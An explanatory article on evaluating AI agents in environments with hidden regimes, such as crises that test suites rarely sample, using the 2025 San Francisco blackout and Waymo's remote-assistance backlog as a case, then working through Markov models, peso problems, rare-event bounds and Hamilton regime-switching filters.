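# Evaluating AI agents in environments with hidden regimes that test suites rarely sample

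## What a hidden regime is and why an average score misses it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal, such as driving a passenger across a city or settling a customer's refund request. Developers usually evaluate an agent by running it on a test suite, which is a collection of test cases, and averaging the scores. The average predicts later performance well if the test cases resemble what the agent will meet in use. Often they don't, because many environments alternate between states that nobody has labelled, and test suites mostly sample the most common one. Markets have calm years and crashes, shops have ordinary months and months when a supplier fails, and fraud comes in waves. If an agent does well in the common state, doing badly in the others may barely lower its average. The methods for dealing with this come from older fields,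 including econometrics, bank stress testing and rare-event simulation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had planned for this by having its driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

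Waymo's cars also blocked streets. At some dark signals, a car asks remote assistance, a team of people who check the situation and reply, to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits in place for an answer. Replies usually come promptly. Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service. Some signals were out by noon, and for the first hours the cars had no notable trouble getting past them. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not go on without outside help. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on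 by itself, and some had nothing to do with dark signals.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city's records are patchy, and its officials think they undercount badly because staff had more urgent work than logging robotaxis. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service.

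The backlog grew as any queue does when requests arrive faster than they are cleared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 assistants each clear two requests a minute, so together they can handle 100. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 110, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a car that asks for confirmation has 600 requests ahead of it and waits six minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. (The real numbers are not public. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted that Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.) Each crossing is no harder than before. A car tested alone at one dark signal passes at either volume, and it would also pass 7,000 such tests run one after another. An agent that passes a case alone can fail it when a regime makes many such cases arrive together, because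 the cases then compete for a shared resource.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. He labelled this as speculation, and Waymo's own account confirms only the backlog. Evaluators make the same assumption of independence when they score test cases separately and average the results.

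People disagree about whether anyone should have seen it coming. Waymo told the CPUC that the circumstances were a "novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Both can be right, because power cuts recur, but one this large had not happened before with this many driverless cars on the road.

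### What has changed since

Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that staff can step in earlier. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which in effect supplies a label that had been missing. This gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had set up a triage system and given its hotline staff more training, but it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

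California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. The blackout may have influenced the last revisions, but it did not prompt the rules, because the DMV had published a first draft in August 2024. Under the rules, as summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV, which could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, can now also limit the company's fleet size or area of operation.

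The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a small reporting rule that is the most useful provision for an evaluator. When a company reports an immobilised car, it must state whether several of its cars stopped at the same time. Evaluators can use that answer to find blackouts in the data afterwards. The testing requirement is less helpful, because a company could drive the 50,000 miles required in each phase before it moves to the next (500,000 for heavy vehicles) without meeting a single power cut. The DMV also asks for a structured safety case, where a company could address how its cars handle power cuts.

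The legislature went further with a law known as SB 1246. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires stronger operator support from 2028. Senator Dave Cortese's office, in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, named the blackout among the reasons for the bill and listed a duty to inform cities where the vehicles are during a system-wide failure. (The release puts the number of stalled Waymo vehicles at about 1,500. That is more cars than Waymo had in the area, and is probably the count of stops.)

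The CPUC has moved more slowly. San Francisco asked it to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and beyond (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). Its proposed decision in September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions, permits and airports but not outages, though the proceeding remains open. The DMV's latest restriction, which has barred Waymo from freeways since 11 November 2026, has a different cause. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* attributes it mainly to cars that drove into active construction zones.

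### Terms

An *episode* is one complete, scored run of the agent on one task or over one period, such as one taxi trip or one refund request from the customer's first message to the decision. A *regime* is a state of the environment that lasts for a while and changes how well the agent does. *Regime-conditional performance* is the agent's average score within one regime.

A regime is *hidden* if no label in the data identifies it, so an evaluator has to infer it or bound its effect. A regime can be hidden even when people notice it. Everyone in the affected districts of San Francisco knew the power was out, but a trip log with no column for power cuts would show only a run of odd delays.

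A *spell* is one unbroken stay in a regime. The blackout was a single spell, even though it contained thousands of crossings. *Occupancy* is the long-run share of time the environment spends in a regime. The *test mix* is the share of each regime in the test suite, and the *deployment mix* is the share of each in actual use. Average scores mislead mostly because these two mixes differ.

### Regimes, noise, drift and breaks

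Scores also vary because of random noise, which is luck that does not carry over from one episode to the next. For example, one customer writes a muddled complaint and the next writes a clear one. Running more episodes averages out this noise, but it doesn't show how the agent performs in a regime the suite never visited. Ten thousand extra refund requests from ordinary months only make the estimate for ordinary months more precise.

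Gradual drift is a slow change that does not reverse, as when customers come to send photographs instead of text. A permanent break is a sudden change that does not reverse, such as a new law that doubles the period in which customers can return goods. Old scores lose value with age under drift, and after a break they describe conditions that no longer exist. Because a regime comes back, scores from a crisis five years ago may be the most informative in the whole record, and an evaluator who mistakes the crisis for a permanent break will throw them away. The first month of a crisis looks much like the first month of a permanent change, and it may not be possible to tell which it was until the recovery.

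One case can also involve more than one category. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests during its early deployment, and by its account they worked well in smaller outages. But performance during a power cut depended on the number of cars as well as on the power cut itself, so once the fleet had grown, the good record from earlier outages was a poor guide to this one. Regime-conditional performance can drift, though it is easy to treat it as a fixed property of the agent.

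### A model with two states

The simplest model of an environment that switches is a two-state Markov chain. At each time step, the environment is in one of two states. The chance that it switches before the next step depends only on its current state, not on how long it has been there.

For example, an agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. Its environment has ordinary months and crisis months, when a carrier or large supplier has failed and customers claim refunds for goods that are late, lost or stuck. An ordinary month is followed by a crisis month with probability 0.01, and a crisis month is followed by an ordinary month with probability 0.20. The agent resolves 98% of episodes correctly in ordinary months and 70% in crisis months.

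| This month | Next month ordinary | Next month crisis | Average spell | Occupancy | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 months | 95.2% | 98% |
| Crisis | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 months | 4.8% | 70% |

Of the last three columns, the success rates are assumptions and the other two are calculated. The average length of a spell is one divided by the chance of leaving, so a crisis lasts 1/0.20 = 5 months on average. Occupancy can be calculated because, over a long period, the environment must enter crises as often as it leaves them. If *c* is the share of months in crisis, exits happen in 0.20*c* of all months and entries in 0.01(1 − *c*). Setting the two equal gives *c* = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

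That is an average of one crisis every 105 months, or nearly nine years. If the shop's developers build their test suite from the requests of one randomly chosen calendar year, there is about an 85% chance that the year contains no crisis month, so even careful developers can miss the regime.

A *hidden Markov model* is a Markov chain whose state the observer can't see. Each state produces its own pattern of data. For the shop, the data might be the daily number of refund requests and the share of them that mention a late parcel. Both are usually low in ordinary months and high in crises, but the patterns overlap because an ordinary month can have a bad week, so the observer can only assign a probability to each state. Statisticians estimate these probabilities and the chances of switching between states from the data.

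### What the average leaves out

One identity connects the agent's results in each regime to its overall result:

overall performance = sum over all regimes of (occupancy × regime-conditional performance)

For the refund agent, this gives 0.952 × 98% + 0.048 × 70% = 96.7%. A suite's score follows the same formula, with the test mix in place of occupancy. A suite without crises contains only ordinary months, so the agent scores 98% on it.

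The agent gets 3.3% of requests wrong, two thirds more than the 2.0% the suite implies, although the gap of 1.3 percentage points is small enough to mistake for noise. Ordinary months contribute 1.9 points of the 3.3% and crisis months 1.4. Crises therefore cause 43% of all failures while taking up less than 5% of the time, and the suite contains no crises. The failures are also bunched together. During a crisis, the shop mishandles 30 of every 100 requests for about five months, when its staff have the least time to fix the mistakes.

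Correcting the average does not fully solve the problem either. A second agent might succeed in 97% of episodes in ordinary months and 90% in crises, which gives it the same overall performance as the first agent, 96.7%. It would score one point lower on the ordinary suite, so a shop that chose by that score would pick the first agent, which fails three times as often in a crisis. Testing can't settle whether the shop should care more about the average or about crises, because that depends on how much harm a failure does in ordinary months and in crises.

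The identity holds only if episodes arrive at the same rate in every regime, because occupancy measures time while most suites and most users count episodes. The refund example assumes equal rates, but a crisis often brings more work. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls on the day of the blackout than on an average day. If crisis months brought the shop three times as many refund requests, crises would account for 13% of episodes in deployment. The agent's overall success would then be 94.3%, and 69% of its failures would happen in crises, even though its success rate within each regime had not changed.

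### Holidays, crises and attacks

How far an evaluator can trust any of these numbers depends on what determines when the regime occurs. Holidays follow the calendar, so anyone can label the days in advance, count them exactly and pick out last year's episodes for comparison. That makes a holiday peak barely a hidden regime, but people still overlook it. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that state rules do not cover how such vehicles operate "during major incidents, planned or not". He added that manual overrides reportedly had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. A marker for blacked-out regions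 has no obvious use when the problem is a crowd.

Crises are unscheduled, and people recognise them late. In San Francisco the first traffic signals failed at noon, and Waymo suspended its service almost six hours later. Because the agent works through the start of a crisis with its ordinary settings and no warning, its performance in that period should be scored separately. Crises are also often identified by the damage they cause, which can bias an evaluation. An alert triggered by a surge in requests for help detects the outages that troubled the cars and misses those they handled well, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would make the agent look worse in outages than it is. The two-state chain is a tolerable first approximation for crises but a bad fit for holidays, whose dates and lengths are fixed.

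The timing of adversarial periods may depend on the agent itself. In 2023, according to the California Assembly, activists in California immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, a trick worth repeating because it worked. Fraudsters who discover that a refund agent accepts a certain story will likewise use it again, and bring others, until someone closes the gap. An agent that is easy to fool therefore spends more of its time under attack than a tougher one would in the same shop. The identity still holds, but occupancy now depends on the agent as well as the environment, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply it to every agent. Old records mislead for the same reason. Replaying last year's fraud against a new agent measures how well it resists attacks that people designed for its predecessor.

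## Choosing what to estimate and counting the evidence for it

The refund agent has at least four correct success rates: 98% on an ordinary test suite, 96.7% averaged over time, 94.3% averaged over requests if crises triple their number, and 70% during a crisis. An evaluator has to decide which rate a decision depends on before asking whether the record is long enough, because a record long enough to estimate one rate can contain almost no evidence about another.

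### Five quantities and what each is for

The *long-run average* is the agent's average score over the deployment mix. It is useful for budgeting, such as deciding how many staff to keep over the next ten years to correct the agent's mistakes. It is also useful to a vendor whose agent works in hundreds of shops, since good months in one shop offset bad months in another. It is of little use to a single shop that could not survive one bad half-year.

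*Performance in each regime* matters when the shop can act differently in each, for example by handing late-parcel claims to people once a carrier fails. Another shop can reuse these figures by weighting them by its own deployment mix, provided its crises resemble those in the record.

*Performance in the worst regime* suits a buyer or regulator who wants a guaranteed minimum and doesn't trust anyone's estimate of the mix of regimes. Splitting "crisis" into carrier failures and supplier failures can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the environment. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in each of ten regimes, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of two points, the lowest of the ten will average about 87%. Worst-share performance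 is the average over the worst-served cases that make up at least a stated share of all cases. It depends less on how the evaluator draws the boundaries between regimes.

The *probability of a ruinous episode* is the chance of a failure so severe that no number of good episodes makes up for it. It matters when deciding whether to limit what the agent can do, buy insurance or not use the agent at all. *Loss around a switch* is the extra failure after the regime changes and before the agent or its operators have adapted. It determines how quickly an alarm has to go off and whether standby staff are worth paying for.

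Two invented agents show how much the choice of what to estimate matters. The rulebook agent is the original refund agent, which follows the shop's written policy. The precedent agent copies how staff settled similar requests in recent weeks. It does slightly worse than the rulebook agent in ordinary months, because some precedents are poor. It does badly in the first month of a crisis, when all its precedents come from ordinary times. After that it has crisis cases to copy and recovers, while the rulebook agent meets more and more situations the policy does not cover. A ruinous episode is a mistaken refund of over $100,000. The rulebook agent makes one such refund in every million episodes and the precedent agent one in every 100,000. The shop handles 2,000 requests a month.

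| Quantity | Rulebook agent | Precedent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average success | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Success in ordinary months | 98% | 96% |
| Success in crisis months (the worst regime for both) | 70% | 90% |
| Success in the first month of a crisis | 78% | 70% |
| Chance of a ruinous refund within a year | 2.4% | 21% |

The rulebook agent does better than the precedent agent in every row except crisis months. Either vendor could pick a row that favors its agent, so the shop should write down which quantity it will compare before anyone sees the scores. The rulebook agent's lead on the long-run average depends on how common crises are. They take up one month in 21, but if they took up more than one in 11, the precedent agent would have the higher average.

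### Why ten thousand episodes can be one observation

At 2,000 requests a month, a five-month crisis gives the shop 10,000 crisis episodes. The usual formula puts the standard error of a 70% success rate at less than half a percentage point. That is right for estimating how well the agent handled this crisis, but far too small for predicting how well it will handle the next one, because all 10,000 episodes share the same failed carrier, season and overworked staff.

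Suppose the agent's true success rate varies from crisis to crisis around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An estimate for crises in general that is based on one crisis then has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many episodes that crisis contains. The 10,000 episodes from one crisis are worth about as much as one episode from each of 21 crises. Ten crises with 100 episodes each would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points with a tenth of the data. Evidence on a regime should therefore be counted in spells rather than episodes.

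In practice nobody would know the 10-point figure either, because estimating how much crises differ takes at least two crises, and even two give only a very rough estimate. An evaluator whose record contains one crisis therefore has to get the margin of error for the next one from other shops' records or from judgement.

Relying on a single crisis is less of a problem when comparing two agents than when estimating how well one performs. If both agents process the same 10,000 requests, whatever made this crisis easy or hard affects both and partly cancels out of the difference between their results. But the precedent agent might do better during a carrier's strike and the rulebook agent during a supplier's bankruptcy, and we can't learn that from one crisis.

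### What a two-year record is likely to contain

The number of spells in a record depends on how long they last. Let *q* be the chance of leaving a regime each month and *L* the average length of a spell in months. Every spell lasts at least one month. With probability 1 − *q* it continues into the next month, and the expected remaining time is then *L* again, because the chance of leaving doesn't depend on how long the spell has lasted. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*q*. Individual spells vary widely. A fifth of crises end after one month, and about a tenth last more than ten.

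In a 24-month record that starts from an ordinary month, a crisis has 24 chances to begin, each with probability 0.01. The probability that the record contains no crisis is 0.99^24, or about 79%. The shop would need to keep records for about 25 years to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

Persistence also makes estimates of occupancy less precise. In a two-state chain, the correlation between one month's state and the next is one minus the two switching probabilities, here 1 − 0.01 − 0.20 = 0.79 (unrelated to the 79% above). Between months that are *k* apart, the correlation is 0.79^*k*. Compared with independent months, a correlation of *r* between neighbouring months multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + 2(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …), which sums to (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). For the shop that is 1.79/0.21, or about 8.5, so 24 months count as about three independent ones. This formula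 is for long records. The exact factor for 24 months is about 7, so they still count as fewer than four independent months.

With so little evidence, the standard error of the estimated occupancy is nearly 12 points, for a true value of 4.8%. A two-year record would usually contain no crisis, giving an estimate of zero, while a single five-month crisis would make the estimate 21%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take more than 300 years of data. Logging the state daily gives 730 observations in two years instead of 24, but each day is so similar to the one before that they are still equivalent to only about three independent observations.

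### The peso problem

Economists have long worked with records that lack the most important event. They call this the *peso problem*, a term usually credited to Milton Friedman. Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than comparable American ones. Anyone who averaged the returns over those years would have concluded that the extra interest carried no risk. Friedman attributed the higher rates to depositors' fear of a devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell 46%.

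If a fall of that size had a 5% chance each year (an invented figure), about 2.3 points of extra interest a year would be fair compensation. There would still be a 36% chance of twenty years without a devaluation, and the market would look foolish during those years. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) makes much the same point in general terms, that prices that allow for an extreme possibility can make a sound market look flawed.

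Martin Evans's 1996 survey *Peso Problems* covers returns, the relation between prices and fundamentals, and the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Evans defines a peso problem as arising when the frequencies of states in a sample differ substantially from their true probabilities and the difference distorts the analysis. A test suite with too few crises therefore has a peso problem, just as one with none does.

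Evans also noted that correcting for a peso problem requires knowing the true distribution, but the problem exists only because there are too few data to estimate it. Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001), in *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, tried to get around this by using data from other countries. They were testing the expectations hypothesis, which holds that a long-term interest rate is the average of the short-term rates investors expect, plus a constant. In the early 1980s the five-year US rate reached 15.9%. They calculated that investors who accepted that rate should not have been surprised by short rates as high as 23%, but in the US data the short rate never went above 16.3%. Rates had exceeded 19% in Italy, Japan and Australia.

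Bekaert and his coauthors fitted a three-regime model to seven countries' interest rates, assuming that all seven drew from the same distribution. They then used it to estimate how often samples of ordinary length would make the expectations hypothesis look false even if it were true. Allowing for this considerably weakened the evidence against the hypothesis, but the data still rejected it, so missing regimes explained only part of the anomaly. When they also let the premium on longer bonds vary a little over time, the model passed the test for 12-month and 36-month bonds but failed it for 60-month bonds.

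A shop can use other shops' crises in the same way. Twenty shops whose crises were unrelated would see about two a year between them, compared with one every nine years for a single shop. But pooling assumes that the shops' crises share a common distribution, which is a strong assumption, since a grocer's crises probably don't resemble a furniture seller's. If all twenty shops use the same carrier, their crises will also happen at the same time, and pooling them will add much less evidence than it seems to.

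### Sixty disasters or three

Economists faced this counting problem in the debate over the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe government bills. The historical premium was larger than standard models could explain. In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that investors wanted compensation for rare disasters such as the Great Depression, but most economists thought his explanation required disasters to be implausibly frequent and severe.

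Barro (2006) revived the idea in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* by counting disasters. He found 60 falls of 15% or more in output per person across 35 countries over a hundred years, which gives each country a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster in any year. He counted entries into disaster, which this section calls spells, rather than years spent in disaster, because the start of a war puts a country into a state where a sharp fall is much more likely.

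But 47 of the 60 disasters belong to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War. In a footnote, Barro instead counts three global shocks in the century, or 3% a year. If the 60 disasters were independent, a 95% interval for the annual probability would run from about 1.3% to 2.2%. With three events, it runs from 0.6% to 8.8%. The two counts measure slightly different things, since roughly half the countries escaped a large fall in each global shock, but the narrow interval would require far more independent evidence than the century supplied.

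Julliard and Ghosh (2012), in *Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?*, answered "Probably not." They found the recorded disasters too small to account for the premium unless one struck every 6 to 10 years, whereas Barro's rate implies one every 58 years in a given country. They added that if disasters did follow the pattern needed to explain the puzzle, the puzzle itself would have been unlikely to appear in the data. Chaudhuri, Renault and Wahlstrom (2021) objected to the method, proving that when the size of disasters has no upper limit, the probabilities Julliard and Ghosh calculated from the sample cannot be a reliable guide to investors' beliefs, even in a very large sample. Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, reached an intermediate result using over a century of data from 24 countries.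 Consumption later regained about half of what it lost in disasters, and disaster risk explained a sizable premium, though a much smaller one than in simpler models. Even that much data leaves room for disagreement, so two years of logs from one shop will not settle how often crises occur.

A record that contains no crisis can distort other estimates as well as averages. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM*, which concerns a standard model linking asset prices to consumption, shows that estimates of investors' attitudes to risk can be implausible if investors fear a catastrophe that does not occur in the sample. Developers who tune an agent on quiet months run a similar risk, because the settings that score best in those months may be ones that give up protection against a crisis.

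People can also use the peso problem to excuse any disappointing result. Shares in newly listed companies did poorly after 1970, and some researchers suggested that the period had simply included too few highly successful companies. In *Is IPO Underperformance a Peso Problem?*, Ang, Gu and Hochberg (2007) built a model in which new listings did not underperform on average, and found that bad luck was extremely unlikely to produce a shortfall as large as the real one.

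The same check works for agents. Suppose the precedent agent's vendor argues that its agent would have the better long-run average if the record had contained crises at their true rate. That is true only if crises begin with a probability above 0.02 a month, twice the shop's figure. The chance of two years without a crisis is 62% at 0.02 and 79% at 0.01, so two quiet years are very weak evidence against the vendor's claim. The chance of twenty quiet years is 0.8% at 0.02 and 9% at 0.01, so a record that long would make the vendor's argument look weak.

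### When nothing has failed yet

Observing no failures still puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If episodes are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* episodes without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

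Two years at the shop produce 48,000 episodes. If none ended in a ruinous refund, the rate is probably below 1 in 16,000. Both agents' assumed rates are well below that limit, so we couldn't distinguish the agents by a clean two-year record. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean episodes, or more than twelve years.

The rule of three fails when episodes within a spell are dependent. Suppose an agent makes ruinous refunds only in crises where a gang is circulating forged carrier documents. If the agent gets through 10,000 episodes of one crisis without a ruinous refund, the rule puts the limit at 0.03%. But if that crisis had no gang, none of those episodes tested the agent under the conditions that cause ruinous refunds. The shop has only one clean trial of whether a crisis leads to a ruinous refund, which excludes only probabilities above 95%. Three clean crises lower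 the limit to 63%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 clean crises, or about 500 years at one crisis every 105 months, and clean episodes from ordinary months do not lower the limit for crises.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from RAND, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

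Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much more driving, because testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would mean driving 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

Waymo has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, mostly from carrying the public. That is close to RAND's distance, but it would pass RAND's first test only if it included no deaths. The evidence on more common events is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. An independent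 study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. These results fit RAND's analysis, which found that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable crash rates if the cars performed perfectly.

These calculations treat miles as interchangeable. Waymo's total includes 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, which provide extensive evidence about ordinary driving there. The December 2025 blackout adds only one spell of driving in a blackout, however many miles the cars drove that day.

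### Estimating what the record has never contained

A record can also help estimate the *unseen mass*, which is the share of deployment spent in regimes that never appeared in the record. The standard method for this kind of quantity is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the shop has logged 40 incidents, and six of them are the only examples of their type, the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is about 6/40, or 15%.

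*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. Six of the 40 incidents in the log are of a type that appears nowhere among the other 39, so each of those six would have been a surprise had it come last. If the incidents are independent, any of the 40 was equally likely to come last, so 6/40 estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type.

The 15% is a share of incidents, not of time. To estimate unseen mass as a share of deployment, the shop would need to sort every day or month into a type, including the uneventful ones. The result also depends on how finely the types are divided. Someone who files carrier strikes and carrier bankruptcies separately will have more types that appear once than someone who files both under "carrier failure". The estimate doesn't measure how bad a new type will be.

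The more serious difficulty is that the incidents may not be independent. Suppose the 40 incidents came from ten crises, each of a different type and each producing four incidents. No type appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If the shop counts crises instead, it has ten observations and ten types seen once, so the estimate is 100%. Neither estimate is very reliable, but zero is more dangerous because the shop would conclude that it had seen every type.

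Pananjady and his coauthors show that a longer record does not necessarily fix this. They consider a "sticky" Markov chain, which usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to one chosen at random from a very large number of states. If the chance of a jump is at most a quarter per step, and the possible states far outnumber the observations, the record misses at least 75% of the true distribution on average. The Good–Turing estimate of this missing share averages no more than the chance of a jump, so if that chance were one in a hundred, the estimate would average 1% or less.

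Their remedy is to remove each observation in turn, along with a window of its neighbours, and check whether its type appears in the rest of the record. The window has to be longer than the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the chain's state barely depends on where it started. The mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to the mixing time divided by the length of the record, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can do much better. The shop's two-state chain has a mixing time of six months, so a two-year record contains only four mixing times, too few for the guarantee to mean much. Counting each spell once is a simpler fix for a short log, but it requires knowing when each spell began and ended, which the log does not record for a hidden regime.

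## Labelling regimes from data about the environment

A shop needs to know which months were crises before it can count them or score its agent in them. If nobody recorded this at the time, an evaluator can infer it from data that a crisis would have changed, such as the number of customers asking where their parcels are. This gives a probability that each month was a crisis, and any error in those probabilities carries over into the agent's scores.

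### Choosing what to measure

The best data depend on the environment. In a market, volatility (the typical size of price movements) usually rises in a crisis. For an agent that works through other companies' software, the evaluator might track traffic and how often those services return errors. The refund shop could use complaint volume, but customers complain more both when parcels are late and when the agent handles their refunds badly. If the shop counts both kinds of complaint, it is more likely to label months in which the agent did badly as crises, which is the same bias as in Waymo's alert for surges in requests for help. A safer measure is the share of customers whose first message, before the agent has replied, mentions a late parcel.

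The difference between the measure's averages in the two regimes also has to be large compared with its variation within each regime. Suppose the share of parcels that arrive late averages 10% in ordinary months and 22% in crises, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both. A cutoff halfway between the averages, at 16%, would misclassify 6.7% of the months in each regime. Adding a second, equally good measure would reduce that to 1.7% if the two varied independently within each regime, but only to 5.7% if they had a correlation of 0.8 there. Counting customers who ask to track a parcel therefore adds little, since they are mostly the customers whose parcels are late. The carrier's notices of closed depots may add more.

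### Hamilton's regime-switching model

The standard method comes from the study of recessions. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled the growth of US output as switching between a regime of positive average growth and one of negative average growth. The economist never observes the regime and must infer it from the growth figures. Hamilton found that the switches were a recurrent feature of the US business cycle, and suggested that the model could be used to define recessions objectively.

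*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) uses a simpler version with two parts as an introduction. The first is an *emission density* for each regime, a curve that gives the relative likelihood of each value of the data in that regime. For the shop, these are two normal curves, centred on 10% and 22%. The second is the *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities of moving from each regime to each of the others. The shop's switching probabilities are still 0.01 for entering a crisis and 0.20 for leaving one.

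In the 1989 model, growth also depended on how far earlier growth had been from the average for the regime in effect at that time. Hamilton therefore treated each combination of present and past regimes as a state, so two regimes and one lag make four states. The shop would need to do the same if a backlog of complaints carried over from one month to the next. Other versions let the switching probabilities depend on something observable, such as the date, so they suit holiday peaks better.

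### Updating the probabilities month by month

The *Hamilton filter* goes through the record in order and repeats two steps, predict and update. Suppose that at the end of September the probability that the shop is in a crisis is 2%. The predict step uses the transition matrix to work out the probability for October before any October data arrive:

predicted probability = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6%

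In October, 18% of first messages mention a late parcel. That is two standard deviations above the ordinary average and one below the crisis average, so the emission densities are 0.0135 for an ordinary month and 0.0605 for a crisis. The update step combines them with the prediction by Bayes' rule:

filtered probability = (0.0258 × 0.0605) / (0.0258 × 0.0605 + 0.9742 × 0.0135) = 10.6%

October's data are over four times as likely in a crisis as in an ordinary month, but crises are so rare that October is still probably ordinary. The share of late parcels then rises to 20% in November and 21% in December.

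| Month | Late-parcel share | Predicted | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 18% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 88.8% |
| November | 20% | 9.4% | 67.5% | 98.0% |
| December | 21% | 54.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The last column uses the whole record. Smoothing starts from the final month and works backwards, correcting each filtered probability by comparing the next month's smoothed probabilities with its predicted ones. November's smoothed probability of a crisis is more than ten times what the filter predicted, and a crisis in November is much more likely if October was one too. October's probability therefore rises:

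0.1061 × (0.80 × 0.9805 / 0.0938 + 0.20 × 0.0195 / 0.9062) = 88.8%

If the late-parcel share had instead fallen to 11% in November, October's probability would have dropped to 2.6%.

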